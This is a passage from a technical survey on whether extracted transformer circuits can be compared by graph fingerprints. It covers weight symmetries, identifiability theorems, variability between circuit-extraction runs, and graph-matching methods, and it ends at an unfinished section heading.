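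The kernel reached a purity of 0.760, compared with 0.754 for clustering by the direction each feature writes into the model and 0.854 for simple token counts. The 0.754 is probably the share of features dominated by symbols, which is also the purity of putting every feature in one cluster. The kernel found one cluster with a majority of letter-based features, and lost it when Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues removed the edges, so the edges carry some information, but less than the token counts do. These graphs also describe the text that activates a feature, and two features could respond to the same text but have different roles in a circuit.

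### Learning to find circuits

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a graph neural network to find circuits. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using its neighbours' numbers, much as colour refinement updates colours. In this one, each node represents a connection in a transformer, described by activations and gradients, and the network predicts which connections belong to the circuit. They trained it on 25 small transformers with known circuits and tested it on 16 others.

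The median AUROC was 0.946, and removing all exchange between neighbours lowered it only to 0.926. The difference was larger when the predicted circuit could have no more edges than the true one. With the exchange, a median of 53 per cent of the predicted edges were correct and 46 per cent of the true edges were found, compared with 38 and 30 per cent without it. Graph structure therefore helps to locate a circuit, but this test doesn't measure whether two circuits are the same.

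### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how often circuits that are known to compute different things share a fingerprint. Measuring this requires models with planted algorithms, so that researchers know in advance what each circuit computes. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 84 of them, a compiler turns a short program into transformer weights, and a new transformer then learns to carry out the same computation with more realistic weights.

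Tan and colleagues came close to making this measurement when they removed duplicates from the benchmark. They dropped 48 models because their circuits matched those of 8 models they kept, at the level of heads and MLPs. No matter how those 56 models are divided among the eight circuits, at least 168 of the 3,403 pairs among the 83 usable program-based models (about 5 per cent) must have identical circuits. If their tasks all compute different functions, even a complete fingerprint of the wiring would have a collision rate of at least about 5 per cent on this benchmark.

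A full experiment would also need circuits that perform the same task with different algorithms, since researchers are most likely to confuse those. The six hundred transformers that Sun and Toneva built for checking lists of numbers are a good starting point. Researchers would extract a circuit from each model with the same settings, remove every node name except the inputs' and outputs', and look for collisions as in the earlier test. Because they would know each model's algorithm, they could count two kinds of error: pairs with different algorithms but equal fingerprints, and pairs with the same algorithm but different fingerprints.

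The second count matters because the earlier calculation of the probability of a match assumed that matching pairs always have equal fingerprints. Isomorphic graphs do, but two circuits can carry out the same algorithm with different parts. Suppose that one pair in ten matches and the collision rate is 5 per cent. If every matching pair has equal fingerprints, a pair with equal fingerprints has a 69 per cent chance of being a match. If only one matching pair in five has them, the chance falls to 31 per cent.

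Sun and Toneva's 150,000 pairs of models with different algorithms cover only 15 pairs of algorithms, because the hundred models for each algorithm are variants of one hand-written transformer. Finding no collisions among 15 independent pairs would rule out only collision rates above about 20 per cent. Adding hand-written algorithms would strengthen the evidence more than adding variants.

Errors in extraction would affect both counts. When Tan and colleagues limited ACDC to circuits no larger than the known ones, it recovered a median of 56 per cent of the true edges. ACDC could therefore easily extract different graphs from two models with the same planted circuit. Running the experiment on both the planted and the extracted circuits would show how much of the error comes from the fingerprint and how much from the extraction.

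The next step would be to test fingerprints on ordinary language models. Sun and Toneva cite earlier analyses of the name task that found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one across the Pythia models. A useful fingerprint should separate the two GPT-2 models from the Pythia models. Simple counts would probably fail, because those analyses also found that larger models use more components even when the algorithm stays the same.

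## Why the same wiring can compute different things, and different wiring the same thing

When a larger model uses more components for the same algorithm, its circuit has a different graph but computes the same thing. Two circuits can also have identical graphs and compute different functions, because a bare graph doesn't record what each node does with its inputs.

### One wiring, several functions

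In circuit A from the earlier sections, four units each read two neighbouring inputs around a ring, and the output counts the active units. Suppose each unit adds its two inputs and becomes active if the total reaches a threshold. A threshold of 2 makes them AND units, as before, and a threshold of 1 makes them OR units. If only x1 is on, the AND version outputs 0 and the OR version outputs 2, because units 1 and 4 both read x1. The two versions agree only when all four inputs are off or all four are on, which is 2 of the 16 input strings.

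Both versions have the same edges and weights, so every fingerprint of the bare graph is equal, including the canonical form, which is a complete invariant. Equal canonical forms guarantee that the wiring matches, but this wiring can compute either function.

Changing a weight can have the same effect. In the three-neuron network from the first section, changing the third neuron's outgoing weight from −3 to 3 raises the output on input (3, 1) from 5 to 17.

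### What the graph must record

Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, define a network by the sizes of its layers, a weight for every connection, a threshold (or bias) for every node, and one non-linear function that all the nodes share. A transformer circuit has several kinds of node, so its graph has to record more:

- the operation at each node, with any internal parameters, such as the matrices of an attention head
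- the weight of each edge
- the bias or threshold of each node
- the role of each edge, if a node treats its inputs differently, as an attention head does with queries, keys and values
- the names of the inputs and outputs
- the values that replace whatever the extraction removed.

If an isomorphism preserves all of these, the two circuits compute the same function. The inputs have equal values in both circuits. If every node that feeds v has the same value as its counterpart, then v and φ(v) apply the same operation to the same numbers, so their values are equal too. Repeating this step from the inputs forward shows that the outputs are equal.

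ACDC circuits lack most of this information. Attribution graphs have edge weights, but each weight depends on how active the source node was on one prompt. An edge of weight 6 could be activity 2 times strength 3 in one model, and activity 3 times strength 2 in another. If both sources have activity 1 on the next prompt, the edge has weight 3 in the first model and 2 in the second. So even an exact match between two attribution graphs is evidence about only one prompt.

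### Different graphs for one function

The simplest way to change a network's graph without changing its function is to split a neuron. In the three-neuron network, neuron 2 has incoming weights (0, 1) and an outgoing weight of 5. Here two neurons, 2a and 2b, replace it:

| Hidden neuron | Weights in | Weight out | Value on input (3, 1) | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
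| 2a | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2b | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −3 | 2 | −6 |

The output is still 5. The two networks also agree on every other input, because 2a and 2b always have equal values and their outgoing weights add up to 5. Outgoing weights of 7 and −2 would work too. If only non-zero weights count as edges, the graph grows from 6 nodes and 7 edges to 7 nodes and 9 edges, so the two networks differ even in node count.

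Attention heads can be split in the same way. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, replace one head with two that have the same attention pattern and divide its output between them. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) merges all the heads in a layer that have the same score matrix, which determines how strongly tokens attend to each other. Circuits that compute the same function can therefore have different numbers of heads.

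A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero adds a node to the graph without changing what the network computes. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe less obvious cases in networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a second-layer neuron never activates if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs from the first layer are never negative.

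A connection can also be idle if the neurons at its two ends are never active at the same time. Suppose a network with one input x has two first-layer neurons, u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), and a second-layer neuron d = max(0, v + wu) with w ≤ 0. When x is positive, v is 0, so d is 0 for any such w. When x is negative, u is 0, so w has no effect. The network therefore computes the same function with w = −1, where an edge connects u and d, as with w = 0, where there is no edge.

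Activation patching would give different circuits for these two networks even though they agree on every input, because it creates a combination of values that no real input produces. If we run the network with w = −1 on x = −2 and overwrite the edge from u to d with its value from a run on x = 2, d falls from 2 to 0, so ACDC would keep the edge. The network with w = 0 has no such edge.

**Rescaling and sign flips** change the weights without changing the wiring or the network's output. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number if we divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, neuron 1 above could have incoming weights (10, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.2. In a network that uses tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse the sign of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Sign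 flips and reordering together give a layer of ten tanh neurons about 3.7 billion equivalent settings. Both rescaling and sign flips are easy to undo before computing a fingerprint, for example by scaling every ReLU neuron's incoming weights to length 1.

If no non-linear function separates two adjacent layers, only the product of their weight matrices affects what they compute together. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) writes such a pair as UVᵀx. Replacing U by US and V by V(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix S. For example, one network computes h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, then y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = h₂. A second network computes h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₂, then y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₂. Both return their inputs, but the first has four edges and the second has six. A third network could do the same with two edges and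 no hidden layer.

Every attention head contains two such pairs, since its query and key weights matter only through their product, as do its value and output weights. Treating the whole head as one node hides this freedom. Many current models also use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between queries and keys that depends on the distance between tokens. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, with this encoding, only changes compatible with the rotations preserve the function. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the freedom in the query and key weights from 4,096 independent numbers to 64.

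**Rotations of the residual stream.** We can also rotate the running sum that all heads and MLPs share without changing the network's output, provided that every component that writes to it applies the rotation and every component that reads from it reverses it. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must use the same rotation. This works exactly with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size, because rotation doesn't change that size. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. But SliceGPT, a compression method, rewrites such models in RMSNorm form without changing their output (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Rotations don't extend to the hidden neurons of an MLP, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately (*Toward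 Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, 2026).

A residual stream with 768 coordinates can be rotated in 294,528 independent ways without changing the wiring of a circuit whose nodes are whole heads. But the exact test that identifies each coordinate by its weights from the vocabulary would classify a rotated copy of a model as a different network.

| Change | Where it preserves the function | Effect on the wiring | Effect on the weights |
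|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a neuron or head | Any activation function | More nodes and edges | Shared between the copies |
| Adding a dead unit | Any activation function | More nodes, usually more edges | Some are arbitrary |
| Rescaling a neuron | ReLU | None | Change |
| Flipping a neuron's signs | tanh | None | Change |
| Changing basis between linear layers | Adjacent linear layers, including those inside heads | Edges can appear or vanish | Change |
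| Rotating the residual stream | RMSNorm, or LayerNorm after rewriting | Edges can appear or vanish if nodes are coordinates | Change |

An unequal fingerprint of the wiring therefore refutes "same wiring", but it doesn't refute "same computation".

### When equal functions imply equal tanh networks

For some kinds of network, two networks compute the same function only if changes from a short list can turn one into the other. Mathematicians call such networks identifiable. If both circuits were identifiable, any fingerprint unaffected by those changes could also be used to refute the claim that they compute the same thing.

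Héctor Sussmann proved the classic result in 1992. As Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, presents it, the theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of h tanh units, which compute

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

The network is reducible if it meets any of these conditions, and irreducible otherwise:

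- Some aᵢ is 0, so unit i has no effect.
- Some bᵢ is 0, so unit i only adds a constant.
- Two units have the same pair (b, c), so one unit could replace both.
- Two units have opposite pairs, (b, c) and (−b, −c), so one unit could replace both after a sign flip.

Two irreducible networks compute the same function exactly when reordering units and flipping signs turns one into the other. Irreducible networks that compute the same function therefore have the same number of hidden units. The result also holds for networks with several inputs and outputs.

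Random weights are almost never reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that training doesn't choose weights at random and may favour redundant ones. The paper therefore gives an algorithm that also handles reducible networks. It removes redundant units, flips signs to make the incoming weights positive, and sorts the units that remain. Suppose a network computes

2 tanh(2x + 1) − 3 tanh(−2x − 1) + 0 · tanh(7x + 4).

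The third unit has no effect, so the algorithm removes it. The first two have opposite incoming weights and biases, so the algorithm merges them into 5 tanh(2x + 1). It reduces two networks of this kind to the same result exactly when they compute the same function, so the result is a complete invariant of the function, which no fingerprint of the wiring can be.

Sussmann's theorem requires exactly equal functions, but separately trained networks compute nearly equal functions at best. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) helps with the nearly equal case by proving inverse stability, which means that if networks of the same width compute functions that get ever closer to an irreducible network's function, their weights must approach that network's weights, up to reordering and sign flips.

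Fefferman and Markel extend the uniqueness result to tanh networks of any depth, and Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, gives the full proof. Under the following conditions, the outputs on all inputs determine the number of layers, their widths and all the weights and biases, up to reordering and sign flips:

- Every weight between adjacent layers is non-zero.
- The biases are non-zero, and no two in the same layer have the same absolute value.
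- The ratio of two weights leaving the same node is never a fraction with a small denominator, where the layer's width determines what counts as small.

The proof extends the network's output to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points called poles. Each pole of a node in one layer has infinitely many poles of the next layer's nodes clustered around it. The number of levels of clustering gives the network's depth, and the spacing of the poles reveals the weights.

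An extracted transformer circuit doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. It usually contains attention heads, and its MLPs rarely use tanh. Even if they did, extraction removes most of the edges, and Fefferman and Markel require every weight to be non-zero. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) places much milder conditions on the weights but still covers only feed-forward networks with certain S-shaped activation functions.

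### Partial results for ReLU networks

The results for deep ReLU networks are weaker. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) consider networks with one output, at least two neurons in every hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they construct a network whose outputs on an open region of inputs determine its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among all networks of that architecture except a negligible set of degenerate ones.

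The proof uses folds, the places where the slope of a ReLU network's output changes. A first-layer neuron creates a flat fold. Folds from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, so if a network has enough crossings, you can tell from the bends which layer each fold comes from. But the theorem guarantees only that some networks have enough crossings for this.

Grigsby and colleagues prove a similar result for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. Random weights in these networks have a positive probability of allowing no function-preserving changes except reordering and rescaling neurons. They also have a positive probability of allowing other such changes, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. Experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards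 one as width and input dimension increase together.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the positive result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. The paper also shows that Sussmann's theorem has no direct counterpart for deep ReLU networks. By that theorem, once redundant units are removed from a one-layer tanh network, its weights are unique up to reordering and sign flips. For deep ReLU networks, the paper constructs whole regions of parameter space where no neuron can be removed, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function.

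Checking a network one layer at a time can miss different weights that compute the same function. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) build networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network isn't. For one class of three-layer networks, they also describe every setting of the weights that computes the same function as a given generic setting, and they give a polynomial-time test for whether two networks compute the same function.

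A single ReLU MLP comes closest to meeting the conditions, because generic networks with one hidden layer have no hidden symmetries. But many transformers use smoother activation functions such as GELU, and a circuit usually spans several layers, with attention and normalisation between the MLPs.

### Attention layers and extracted circuits

Similar theorems now exist for attention. Tran and colleagues describe one for a single multi-head attention layer without rotary encoding. It applies when every weight matrix in the heads has full rank and no two heads in the layer have the same score matrix. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and their heads are identical except for their order and the choice of basis inside each head. A complete attention layer from a trained model will normally meet these conditions, but an extracted circuit is rarely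 a single complete layer.

*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves that in deeper stacks with one head per layer and no masking, MLPs or residual stream, the function determines every layer's score matrix and the combined effect of the value matrices, once all of them are written in the coordinates of the original input. The result requires each score matrix to have a non-zero symmetric part and the combined effect of the value matrices to be non-zero.

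Outside these conditions, a layer can make all the token vectors identical, and then no later score matrix affects the output. Konda also shows that the theorem may be hard to use even where it applies. With softmax attention, the fourth layer's score matrix has no effect on the first 54 derivatives of the output at zero input. Two networks with different fourth layers can therefore be almost impossible to tell apart by their outputs on small inputs.

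Extracted circuits also don't meet the theorems' assumptions because researchers compare them on a limited set of prompts, while the theorems assume exact equality over a continuous range of inputs. When two networks have to match on fewer inputs, their weights can differ in more ways. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives an extreme example with a two-layer network and a single input. As long as the hidden layer's output is never zero, a change to the second layer's weights can offset any invertible change to the first layer's, keeping the output on that input the same. The original and changed networks can still give different outputs on every other input.

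## How the extraction method changes the graph being compared

Two circuits can have different graphs even when they come from the same network and perform the same task. The graph invariants of an extracted circuit depend not only on the network but also on the search order, the prompts, the pruning threshold and the choice of nodes. Many studies extract only one circuit per task, so their results don't show this variation.

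### Several faithful circuits in one small network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has six units and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the units, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Unit v₁ copies x₂, units v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, units v₄ and v₅ both compute the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and v₆ is always 0. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂.

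A circuit keeps some of the units and leaves the rest out of the final XOR. These four circuits all give the right output on every input:

| Units kept | Edges | What can still be removed |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 2 | Nothing |
| v₂, v₄ | 5 | Nothing |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | 6 | v₂ and v₃ together, but no single unit |
| v₁ to v₅ | 12 | Pairs such as v₂ and v₃, but no single unit |

All four are perfectly faithful, but they don't all have the same number of nodes. A search that removes one unit at a time, as ACDC does with edges, would delete v₆ and then stop at the five-unit circuit, because removing any other single unit changes the output. Hadad and colleagues also use verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with its model over a continuous range of inputs. Such a proof shows that the circuit is faithful, but other circuits may be equally faithful.

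Researchers could try to resolve this by always reporting the smallest faithful circuit. But in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show that in multilayer perceptrons, finding a set of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output by itself is NP-hard, even for a single known input. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and many problems of this kind are also hard to solve approximately. These are worst-case results, so some networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a faithful circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but the rest of that circuit may be superfluous.

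*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions. A single network could contain several circuits with no errors, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the same causal tests. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. The identifiability theorems in the previous section concern whether a function determines a network's weights. Here, the behaviour doesn't determine the circuit even though the weights are known.

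### When the extraction depends on node names

ACDC normally tests the attention heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reran it on the name task in GPT-2 with the same threshold but different head orders. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one. When the removed edges carried zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, the circuits grew to about 2,195 edges, with 302 in every circuit and 6,951 in at least one.

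Redundancy alone can cause this. If two heads supply the same information and the model needs only one, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, but then has to keep the other.

Let E(N) be the circuit that a method extracts from network N, and let I be a graph invariant. The fingerprint I(E(N)) is an invariant of the network only if relabelling N never changes it. Renumbering the heads changes the order in which ACDC visits them, so E(N) can change too. If two fingerprints differ, the extracted circuits must differ, but the networks may still be identical except for their numbering.

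Trying the heads in a random order removes the dependence on numbering. A single run then returns a random circuit, but a network and its relabelled copy are equally likely to produce each circuit, up to isomorphism. It therefore makes sense to compare samples of circuits from each network.

Even with random ordering, other choices still affect which circuit the method finds. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients and keeps the top k, gave different circuits when *All Circuits Lead to Rome* changed only the names in the prompts. The definition of faithfulness also matters. With Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.34 when the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and 0.064 when it only had to solve the name task. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. A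 stricter definition of faithfulness seems to allow fewer circuits, but still more than one.

### Searching for circuits that differ

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also searched for circuits that share few edges. It used sheaves, which are circuits that must perform the task when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero. After finding one sheaf, the search started again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

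On the name task, this produced sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5 and 11 per cent.

The two sheaves for the name task have different edge counts, so they are not isomorphic. Low overlap alone would not show this, because two copies of one mechanism in different heads can be isomorphic without sharing an edge.

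*All Circuits Lead to Rome* interprets these sheaves as separate mechanisms that are both active in normal use, but one of its measurements makes that less clear. Deleting the first sheaf's edges from the full model lowers accuracy to 46 per cent, roughly chance, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or other parts of the model interfere with the second sheaf when the first is missing.

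Twenty sheaves for the name task also shared a small core. Only 11 of the 7,382 edges in use appeared in all twenty, but those 11 alone were more than 90 per cent accurate. Just three edges, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, were 86.7 per cent accurate.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that even these three edges aren't essential. Cutting any one of them in the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. When the task is split by the order of the names in the prompt, each half has sparse, accurate circuits that use none of the three. On the undivided task, however, a search that avoided all three edges found no circuit above 80 per cent accuracy. Whether the model has an essential core for the name task therefore depends partly on whether the two name orders count as one task or two.

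### A shared core under varied inputs

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs without penalising overlap and found more common structure. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, and should predict D. They built prompts from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, using fresh prompts for each run, and obtained 75 circuits.

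| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 13.7% |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rare and common tokens overlap by only about 0.37, but two circuits for the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385. Nearly all of the apparent difference therefore also appears between repeated extractions, so the low overlap alone is weak evidence that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism.

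The shared core in the last column shrinks as models grow, largely because an edge must appear in all five conditions to count. If an edge had an independent 90 per cent chance of appearing in each condition, it would appear in all five only 59 per cent of the time, but in at least three 99 per cent of the time. It would appear in all of twenty runs only 12 per cent of the time, which is one reason the intersection of the twenty sheaves is so small. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges found in at least three conditions, they recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the strict core had lost, in every model above 70 million parameters.

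The remaining edges don't seem to be specialised. Adding the edges found only in one band's circuits to the strict core raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. Only about 1 per cent of these edges recurred in all three runs. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

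The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows how different two working circuits can be when the search rewards difference, while Bayat Makou and colleagues show how much the circuits from ordinary ACDC runs tend to overlap. In both studies, a single extracted circuit contains many edges that another equally good one would leave out.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit can pass a test of its nodes but fail a test of its edges. The strict core in Pythia-1.4b has an accuracy of about 12 per cent when only its own edges are active, but about 97 per cent when every outgoing edge of its nodes is active. A claim about wiring has to be tested with only the circuit's own edges active, because the other test includes connections that the extracted graph leaves out.

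### Choosing the graph and the parts to compare

Sheng and Fu studied these choices on a task with known rules. Their models take a short logic problem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and predict the next step. For instance, given proofs of p and q, the model should combine them to prove "p and q". The main models have eight layers and about 416 million parameters. Some are dense, and in others training forces 25 to 90 per cent of the weights to be zero.

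Sheng and Fu extract three kinds of graph from each model:

- The core circuit is a compact set of attention-output channels and MLP neurons that preserves the prediction.
- The extended support graph also includes the parts that read information, direct attention and write results back to the residual stream.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph ranks the components and keeps the smallest tested set whose loss stays within a budget.

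These graphs contain different types of node, so Sheng and Fu never compare graphs of different kinds. Settings can also change a graph within one kind. Raising the loss budget from 0.04 to 0.20 shrank the average pruning graph from 62,173 nodes to 40,566. Representing each head's query and key parts as one node or two also changes the graph, although nearly the same share of available nodes was selected either way in their main comparison.

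The next table compares a dense model with a 75 per cent sparse one. Each comparison uses the ten highest-scoring items from each model. Sheng and Fu report successful predictions and near misses separately. Each connection group combines edges that have the same layer, component types and roles in the task.

| Items compared | Overlap, successes | Overlap, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
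| Random groups, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Attention heads, ties broken by a fixed order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

For two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.666 means about eight shared items, 0.163 means about three, and 0.028 means about one in every two comparisons. The same extracted graphs could therefore support the claim that the models share most of their important heads, or almost none. Many heads have equal scores, and the fixed rule breaks these ties by head number, so it tends to pick same-numbered heads in both models, which makes their circuits look alike. Head order had the opposite effect with ACDC, where it made circuits from one network look different.

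The fixed rule also gave a head overlap of up to 0.95 between models trained from different random seeds. Tie-breaking probably explains much of that agreement too. When Sheng and Fu scored heads by a method that left no ties at the cut-off, the overlap between a dense and a sparse model was 0.006, about the same as for heads chosen at random.

### The within-network control

If two extractions from one network disagree, a mismatch between two networks may come from the method. The remedy is to measure the disagreement within each network and check whether the difference between the networks is larger:

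1. Choose the node types, ablation method, threshold rule and definition of faithfulness, and use the same ones for both networks.
2. Extract several circuits from each network, with fresh prompts, new random seeds and a new head order each time.
3. Remove every node name except those of anchored nodes, even when comparing two circuits from the same network. Otherwise the within-network pairs have an unfair advantage, because their nodes already have names in common.
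4. Compute the same fingerprint, or the same similarity score, for every pair of circuits.
5. Compare the average difference between networks with the average difference within them.

A permutation test can show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. It shuffles the circuits between the two networks and recomputes the gap for every possible split. With three circuits per network, there are ten distinct splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four circuits per network and 0.008 with five. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five extractions per condition for models with a billion parameters or more.

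The spread within a network also determines how much a mismatch is worth. As before, let p be the prior probability that two circuits match, now in the sense of sharing a mechanism, and let q be the collision rate. Let m be the probability that two extractions of the same mechanism have unequal fingerprints. Then

P(match | unequal fingerprints) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Suppose the prior probability p that two circuits match is 0.5, and the probability q that non-matching circuits have equal fingerprints is 0.01. Let m be the probability that matching circuits have unequal fingerprints. If m is 0.05, unequal fingerprints lower the probability of a match to about 5 per cent. If m is 0.95, they lower it only to 49 per cent, so they are almost no evidence against a match. Repeated extractions from one network give an estimate of m, but that estimate is probably too low for two separately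 trained networks.

A complete invariant works poorly on extracted graphs because a single extra edge changes it. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges recurred in all three extractions from the same band, so the canonical forms of two extractions would almost never match. A coarser fingerprint would tolerate more of this noise, but more non-isomorphic graphs would share the same fingerprint.

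Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that a comparison of this kind can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The overlap was 0.789 between repeated circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Both rules were in the same network, so the comparison could use its node names. A test between separate networks would be harder.

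Sheng and Fu's results come close to such a test. Their groups of connections don't depend on head numbers, so the groups can be compared across training seeds. Repeated extractions from one dense model overlapped by about 0.8, while dense models trained from different seeds overlapped by 0.36. This suggests a real difference between the models, but the two figures come from different seeds, extraction code and sets of tasks. The repeated extractions also used the same prompts, so they may understate the variation within a model.

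High agreement between repeated extractions needs to be compared with random selection too. For the 75 per cent sparse model, repeated extractions also overlapped by about 0.8, but random selections from the same candidates overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

If the graphs extracted from two networks differ no more than graphs from repeated extractions of the same network, the comparison is inconclusive. The networks may have the same mechanism, or the extraction may be too noisy to reveal a difference. If the graphs from the two networks differ by clearly more than that, run-to-run noise is an unlikely explanation, but the networks could still carry out the same computation with different wiring.

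A simpler check is to shuffle the heads and neurons in a copy of a network, extract circuits from the original and the copy, and compare them. The two networks are isomorphic, so any systematic difference between their circuits comes from the extraction method.

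## Matching nodes between separately trained networks

A researcher can pair the nodes of one circuit with those of the other, rather than summarise each circuit separately, and measure how much of the circuit this node matching preserves. An isomorphism is a matching that preserves the whole circuit, but between separately trained networks the realistic aim is a matching with a small error.

### The objective

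Let W₁ and W₂ be the two circuits' tables of edge weights, with one row and one column per node. (In earlier sections, these symbols stood for two layers of one network.) A permutation matrix P reorders the second circuit's nodes and turns its table into PW₂Pᵀ. The task is to choose the P that minimises

‖W₁ − PW₂Pᵀ‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. It can reach 0 only if some relabelling preserves every weight. If the tables contain only zeros and ones, it counts the edges that one circuit has and the other lacks.

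*Fast Approximate Quadratic Programming for Large (Brain) Graph Matching* (2011) multiplies out the square. The sizes of W₁ and W₂ don't depend on P, so minimising the difference is the same as maximising

Σ W₁(u, v) · W₂(φ(u), φ(v)),

where φ(u) is the partner of node u and the sum runs over all pairs of nodes. Each term depends on two choices at once, the partner of u and the partner of v. This makes it a quadratic assignment problem, and we can't solve it by choosing the best partner for each node separately.

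Quadratic assignment is NP-hard. To see why, suppose W₂ describes a ring through all n nodes and W₁ describes any undirected graph. The sum reaches its highest conceivable value exactly when the graph contains a ring through every node, and deciding whether a graph contains one is NP-complete. Circuits have no such rings, but their layered structure doesn't make matching easy. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proves that matching the weights of networks with two or more hidden layers is also NP-hard, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best unless P = NP.

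Trying every matching is infeasible because 100 nodes have more than 10¹⁵⁷ orderings, as *Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2021) points out. Practical programs let P contain fractions, improve it step by step, and round the result to a permutation. *A Quotient Space Formulation for Generative Statistical Analysis of Graphical Data* (2019) tested this on random graphs and shuffled copies of them. With continuous edge weights, the program matched every node correctly. Separately trained networks are harder to match because no perfect matching exists between them.

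### Edit distance and circuits of unequal size

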